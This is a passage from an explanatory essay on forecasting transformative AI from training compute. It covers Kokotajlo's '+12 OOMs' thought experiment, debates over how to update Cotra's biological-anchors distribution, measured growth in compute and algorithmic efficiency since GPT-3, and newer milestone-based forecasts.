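Combining programs can raise or lower the joint probability of success. It creates routes that work even if no single program does, such as a language model that is too unreliable to do research alone but good enough to suggest changes for an automatic test to sort out. It also makes the routes more alike. If most of them depend on a language model for ideas, a limit on what language models can learn would hold back nearly all of them. The rough brain copy is the exception, since no leading AI system contains a copied brain, but it also has the least evidence behind it.

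## What the thought experiment implies for forecasts

Nobody will be able to buy 10^35 FLOP soon. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $490 million. At the same price per operation, 10^35 FLOP would cost about $10^17. That is a tenth of the cost at AlphaStar's price, but still roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. Kokotajlo never expected anyone to have such a budget soon. He asked about it because he thought the answer should change estimates of how likely TAI is at budgets companies can reach.

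### Raising the probability below 10^35

In Cotra's model, the probability that TAI is affordable by a given year is the share of her requirements distribution that lies below that year's effective compute. A forecaster who answers 80% to Question Two, instead of her 50%, must place 30 more percentage points of probability below 10^35. Unless all of them fall just below 10^35, TAI also becomes more likely at smaller compute budgets.

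In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo spreads the 30 points in proportion to the probability already there, so the curve below 10^35 keeps its shape and gets taller. For any budget below 10^35,

new probability = old probability × 0.80/0.50 = old probability × 1.6.

A budget that had a 30% chance of being enough now has a 48% chance. In Cotra's forecast, developers can afford that budget slightly after 2040. Her median was slightly after 2050, so the new median is about ten years earlier. The probability of TAI before 2030 rises less in absolute terms, from her 8% to about 13%.

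Kokotajlo considered this estimate conservative, since his own answer at the time was 90% rather than 80%. The proportional rule also creates an abrupt drop in the distribution at 10^35, a number Kokotajlo picked for convenience. It multiplies the probability just below that number by 1.6 and the probability just above it by 0.4, so the curve falls to a quarter of its height. A smooth curve with 80% of its probability below 10^35 would have to start falling earlier, which would put more of the 80% at lower budgets and make the median earlier still.

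### Whether +12 orders of magnitude says anything about +6

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret reviewed the post. They first took it to assume that developers would soon have a trillion times more compute. Kokotajlo explained that he didn't believe this, but their main objection remained. The five programs use something like 10^35 FLOP each, so a reader who finds them convincing learns that about this much is enough. The reviewers objected that this gives the reader no reason to think 10^29 FLOP, a millionth as much, is more likely to be enough. One reviewer compared the argument to a plan for making something with a trillion dollars. The plan is no reason to think that a million dollars would be enough, and if it does work for a million, its author should describe that version.

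Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose you know little about bridges and think that one planned near his hometown might take anywhere from a hundred to a billion tons of steel. You then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You would dismiss estimates far above that and spread their probability across the lower figures, including a few hundred or a few thousand tons, rather than move it all to the figures just below 450,000.

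Collman replied that this works only for someone who knows nothing else about the question. He gave an example with two fair coins:

- If the first coin lands heads, you score 1.
- If the first lands tails and the second lands heads, you score 2.
- If both land tails, you score 3.

The probabilities of the three scores start at 50%, 25% and 25%. Suppose you then see that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. The flips are independent, so the first coin still has a 50% chance of being heads, and the two remaining scores each have a probability of 50%. So all 25 points from the score of 3 go to the score of 2. Spreading them in proportion would wrongly give 67% and 33%.

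For AI, a score of 1 means TAI takes up to about six extra orders of magnitude of compute, a score of 2 means it takes seven to twelve, and a score of 3 means it takes more than twelve. The first coin might stand for whether some unexpected combination of techniques makes TAI much easier to build, and the second for whether existing methods keep improving with scale. If those are independent, Kokotajlo's programs are evidence about the second coin only. Collman guessed, without thinking about it for long, that perhaps 80% of his probability for TAI with very small compute budgets depended on the kind of surprise the first coin represents.

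Kokotajlo pointed out that the coin example doesn't break the rule of deleting false possibilities and rescaling the rest. Seeing heads on the second coin also eliminates half of the ways to score 1, those in which the first coin was heads and the second tails, so rescaling gives the right answer. This is correct. By the same reasoning, evidence that existing methods scale should leave the low-budget probability unchanged only if it also eliminates a matching share of low-budget scenarios, those in which a surprise would have delivered TAI even though existing methods didn't scale.

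### How steep a distribution can reasonably be

Kokotajlo had another argument, which doesn't depend on how anyone updates. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute would be enough, but only 20% for six. The range from seven to twelve then holds 60 percentage points, or ten per order of magnitude. Only 20 points remain for everything above twelve, including the possibility that even repeating evolution would fail. The forecaster must therefore think the requirement is much more likely to be eleven orders of magnitude than thirteen, although both are far beyond anything anyone has tried. Kokotajlo thought nobody knows enough about AI to justify that. In his view, someone with 80% at twelve should have at least 50% at nine and perhaps 25% at six.

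One reviewer defended the steep drop in probability after twelve orders of magnitude. If a trillion times more compute isn't enough, the reviewer argued, something must be fundamentally wrong with the approach, and a further factor of ten is unlikely to fix it. This is a good reason for a low probability at thirteen, but it doesn't explain why so much of the probability should be at ten, eleven and twelve instead of at seven or five. The arguments for the five programs would be almost as strong with a tenth of the compute, and Collman agreed that readers who notice this should move probability out of the top of the range.

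An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a forecaster initially assigns 10% to budgets up to 10^29 FLOP, 40% to budgets between 10^29 and 10^35 FLOP, and 50% to larger budgets, then becomes convinced that the last figure should be 20%.

| How the forecaster places the 30 points | Up to 10^29 | 10^29 to 10^35 | More than 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 10% | 40% | 50% |
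| In proportion | 16% | 64% | 20% |
| As with the two coins | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| With 80% of the low-budget probability unaffected, as Collman guessed | 11% | 69% | 20% |
| Equally likely on both sides of 10^29, as Kokotajlo believed | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The proportional rule and Collman's differ by only five percentage points at 10^29. Kokotajlo's view is much further from both, and the proportional rule cannot produce it. That rule leaves 64% in the middle range, more than the 60% he called overconfident. So most of his case for TAI at small budgets rests on the argument about steepness and on other reasons he left out of the post.

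Joseph Carlsmith's answers fall in between. Besides his 65% for 10^35 FLOP, he gave 25% for 10^29. He denied that 80% at twelve orders of magnitude would require 40% at six. He argued that this would mean spreading the probability evenly over the whole range, which is a much stronger claim than saying it shouldn't have a sharp peak. He seems right. Kokotajlo's graphs rule out the spikiest distributions, but they still allow a wide range of probabilities between 20% and 40% at six orders of magnitude.

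### Which programs carry over to smaller budgets

Who is right about updating depends on which of the programs convinced the reader. With 10^29 FLOP, developers couldn't train a brain-sized network on even one game for as long as AlphaStar trained, because that would take 10^30 FLOP. Simulated evolution would be twelve orders of magnitude short of Cotra's estimate instead of six. Kokotajlo conceded that his calculation for that program is, if anything, evidence against a version with a millionth of the compute. The rough brain copy would get about 30,000 trials instead of ten billion. Someone who answered 80% because of these programs has learned little about what 10^29 FLOP could achieve, and the reviewers' objection fully applies to that person.

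The language model is different because a budget of 10^29 FLOP is enough to train it once on all public text, which takes about 3×10^28 FLOP, with more than half left for reinforcement learning. The next six orders of magnitude would allow a larger search and more practice, but would add no human writing. Scaling laws also describe gradual improvement, so there is no reason to expect these models to become useful only near 10^35. Carlsmith took much of his probability for early dates from this program. A reader who is persuaded mainly by language models should raise the probability at 10^29 considerably, by at least as much as the proportional rule suggests. Since the evidence for language models is much better than for the other four programs, Kokotajlo's conclusion about smaller budgets is better supported than the general rule he used to reach it.

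### Growth in compute since GPT-3

A forecast also depends on how quickly developers move through the distribution. Compute in the largest known training runs rose from 3×10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025, an increase of about 3.2 orders of magnitude, or 4.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold.

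Companies often keep their training compute secret, so larger runs may have gone unreported. Grok 4 was still at the top of Epoch's list in September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened, asking forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. An Epoch researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments.

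Better algorithms add to this. If they make training three times as efficient each year, efficiency grows 243-fold in five years, or by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Combined with the hardware growth, that would mean effective compute grew by about 5.6 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Grok 4's training would then be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020's methods. Kokotajlo and his reviewers disagreed about what to expect from that much compute.

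No AI system has yet changed the world economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. This should reduce the probability that TAI needs only the lowest compute budgets, but not eliminate it, because people need years to learn to use a given amount of compute and an invention takes time to spread through an economy. Some researchers also think xAI used so much compute partly to make up for less efficient algorithms, in which case Grok 4's effective compute was lower. Eliminating that probability entirely, by deleting the first column of the table above and rescaling the rest, would leave a 67% chance that TAI needs between 10^29 and 10^35 FLOP on Kokotajlo's distribution and 76% on the proportional one.

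### How accurate Cotra's forecast was

Cotra gave 2050 as her overall median in 2020 and moved it to 2040 in August 2022. Neither date can be tested yet, but the inputs are easier to check. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that in 2025 John Crox graded a later model by Tom Davidson against Epoch's data and projections. Davidson's model added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of Crox's criticisms apply to Cotra too. He found that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas the forecast was 3.6-fold.

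| Rates per year | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time for 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 forecast, roughly | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Epoch's figures, as Crox used them | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 years |
| From GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 4.4-fold | 3.0-fold | 13-fold | 11 years |

The times in the last column are 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of annual growth. Counting from 2020, the forecast rate gives a date of about 2042 and Epoch's rate gives about 2032. (Cotra's median is later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow once spending and chip prices approached their limits.) The pace of algorithmic progress matters about as much as Question Two, the one Kokotajlo wrote about. Correcting the growth rate moves the date by about ten years, and so does raising the answer to Question Two from 50% to 80%.

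Combining the two corrections gives very early dates. Kokotajlo later took Carlsmith's probabilities, guessed that they imply a 50% chance at about ten extra orders of magnitude, and entered 3×10^33 FLOP into the interactive version of Davidson's model. The model gave a 50% chance of a "singularity" by 2033. That is earlier than the 2040 that Kokotajlo got from 80% with Cotra's growth rates, even though Carlsmith was less optimistic than Kokotajlo about 10^35 FLOP. Some of the difference comes from the self-improvement in Davidson's model. Crox found that the same model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers.

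About three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from algorithms. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can't directly optimize a task that no system has yet performed. Later research found that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet than on hard ones at the frontier. Her adjustment for TAI accounts for about a third of the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress, and the choice of task accounts for the rest.

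Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. nostalgebraist noticed the same weakness at the time, but argued that her forecast mostly depended on computing getting cheaper indefinitely. Marius Hobbhahn also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. He criticized the model for using single values instead of distributions for such important rates, which made the final forecast too confident. This seems to be the most useful lesson, because the model spread its compute requirements over 22 orders of magnitude but treated the rate of movement through that range as almost known.

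Cotra's forecast still compares well with others. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong records on earlier questions. Some questions matched inputs to Cotra's model, and Rose Hadshar and the institute later entered the answers into it. With the superforecasters' numbers, the model gave a 35% chance that TAI would be affordable by 2070 and 60% by 2100, a much later timeline than Cotra's. By 2023, Epoch's data had contradicted some of the tournament forecasts, even though the participants made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date.

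### How firm the growth rates are

Several estimates of algorithmic progress agree well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: Epoch's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of around threefold a year. Over five years, these rates would reduce the compute needed by between 2.3 and 3 orders of magnitude. That range is small compared with the disagreement about how much compute TAI needs.

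But the estimates may not measure one stable quantity. Epoch AI tested particular inventions by measuring how much extra compute a model would need to reach the same loss without them. Three widely used improvements that don't depend on scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold in a small model, which is little more than one year of the supposed trend. If much of the remaining progress comes from inventions that help only large models, multiplying hardware growth by algorithmic growth is misleading. The same invention would multiply effective compute by more at Grok 4's scale than at GPT-3's, so no single number would convert today's compute into its 2020 equivalent. The figure of 10^29 FLOP for Grok 4 could then easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

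Constant rates are also unlikely to last for all twelve orders of magnitude. At Epoch's rates, hardware would have to supply about six and a half and algorithms about five and a half. Cotra thought algorithms could supply only about five, even under the evolution anchor, which she considered the easiest to improve on. The hardware share implies a training run of nearly 10^30 FLOP in the early 2030s. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, this would cost close to a trillion dollars, though chips will presumably get cheaper by then.

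One slowdown could come sooner. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but they can't get longer indefinitely, because a developer who starts training later can use better chips and algorithms. If that third disappeared after 2027, growth would fall from fivefold a year to about threefold, unless developers compensated with more chips.

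In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Abram Demski showed how much the forecast depends on such choices. He extrapolated an older trend of one order of magnitude every six or seven years and estimated that twelve orders of magnitude would take roughly 75 years. Kokotajlo replied that spending would rise as TAI came closer. He was confident that TAI would arrive by 2030 if six extra orders of magnitude were enough with 2020's ideas, and thought it probably would if eight were enough. Growth since then has been at least as fast as his forecast required.

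### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's whole method. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the biological anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an airplane in 1900, but people could by 1920, and an estimate of the engine power needed with 1900 methods wouldn't have predicted the change. Cotra's model includes better algorithms as a steady percentage improvement each year, which can't represent a discovery that changes what is possible.

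He concluded that TAI would come sooner than Cotra expected. If deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, people would spend the intervening decades looking for something better and would probably find it.

Alexander concludes that no such replacement had appeared by 2026. Progress has mostly followed smooth trends in compute and algorithms. The main exception is the jump around 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering, but he considers this too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. He still thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect TAI before 2050, because deep learning is succeeding early. His claim that no replacement had appeared is well supported, but his claim about timing is premature because it judges Yudkowsky's forecast against newer forecasts, and all of them could still be wrong.

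The objection weakens Kokotajlo's argument less than it weakens Cotra's dates. Question Two concerns only the methods of 2020. A much better method would reduce the compute needed and make TAI more likely at every level of compute, so an answer of 80% is a rough minimum. The objection is more serious for anyone who answers 20% and concludes that TAI must be far away, since that conclusion also requires that nobody finds a better method for decades.

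### What forecasters use now

Kokotajlo no longer forecasts mainly from training compute. He recalls adjusting every input in Cotra's spreadsheet around the time of his post and getting a median of about 2030. He now works with the AI Futures Project, which plans to publish quarterly updates from its own model. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

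An automated coder is not the same as TAI, but it has practical advantages as a milestone. A company's behavior would show whether it had built one, whereas nobody can observe how much compute TAI would take with the methods of 2020. The forecast also starts from what current systems can do, especially their time horizons, so it doesn't need to convert FLOP into abilities.

The newer method still combines a measured trend with an uncertain threshold. The AI Futures team guessed that AI would seriously accelerate its own development once its time horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months. If time horizons double every four months, they will take a little over a year to grow from 16 hours to a month of full-time work (about 170 hours), and about 20 months to grow from 16 hours to three months of work. Because these intervals are short, errors in the threshold matter less than they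 did for Cotra, whose anchors were up to thirteen orders of magnitude apart. The method's weak point is that the measured tasks may not resemble real work. Alexander notes that the horizon needed in practice may correspond to quite a different number on METR's graph.

Compute still matters because it drives much of the trend in time horizons. Anyone who extrapolates that trend to 2030 assumes that developers can keep increasing training compute, or that better algorithms will make up the difference. If hardware growth slowed after 2027, forecasters would again need to know how much ability each additional order of magnitude of compute provides, the question Kokotajlo and his reviewers were debating.
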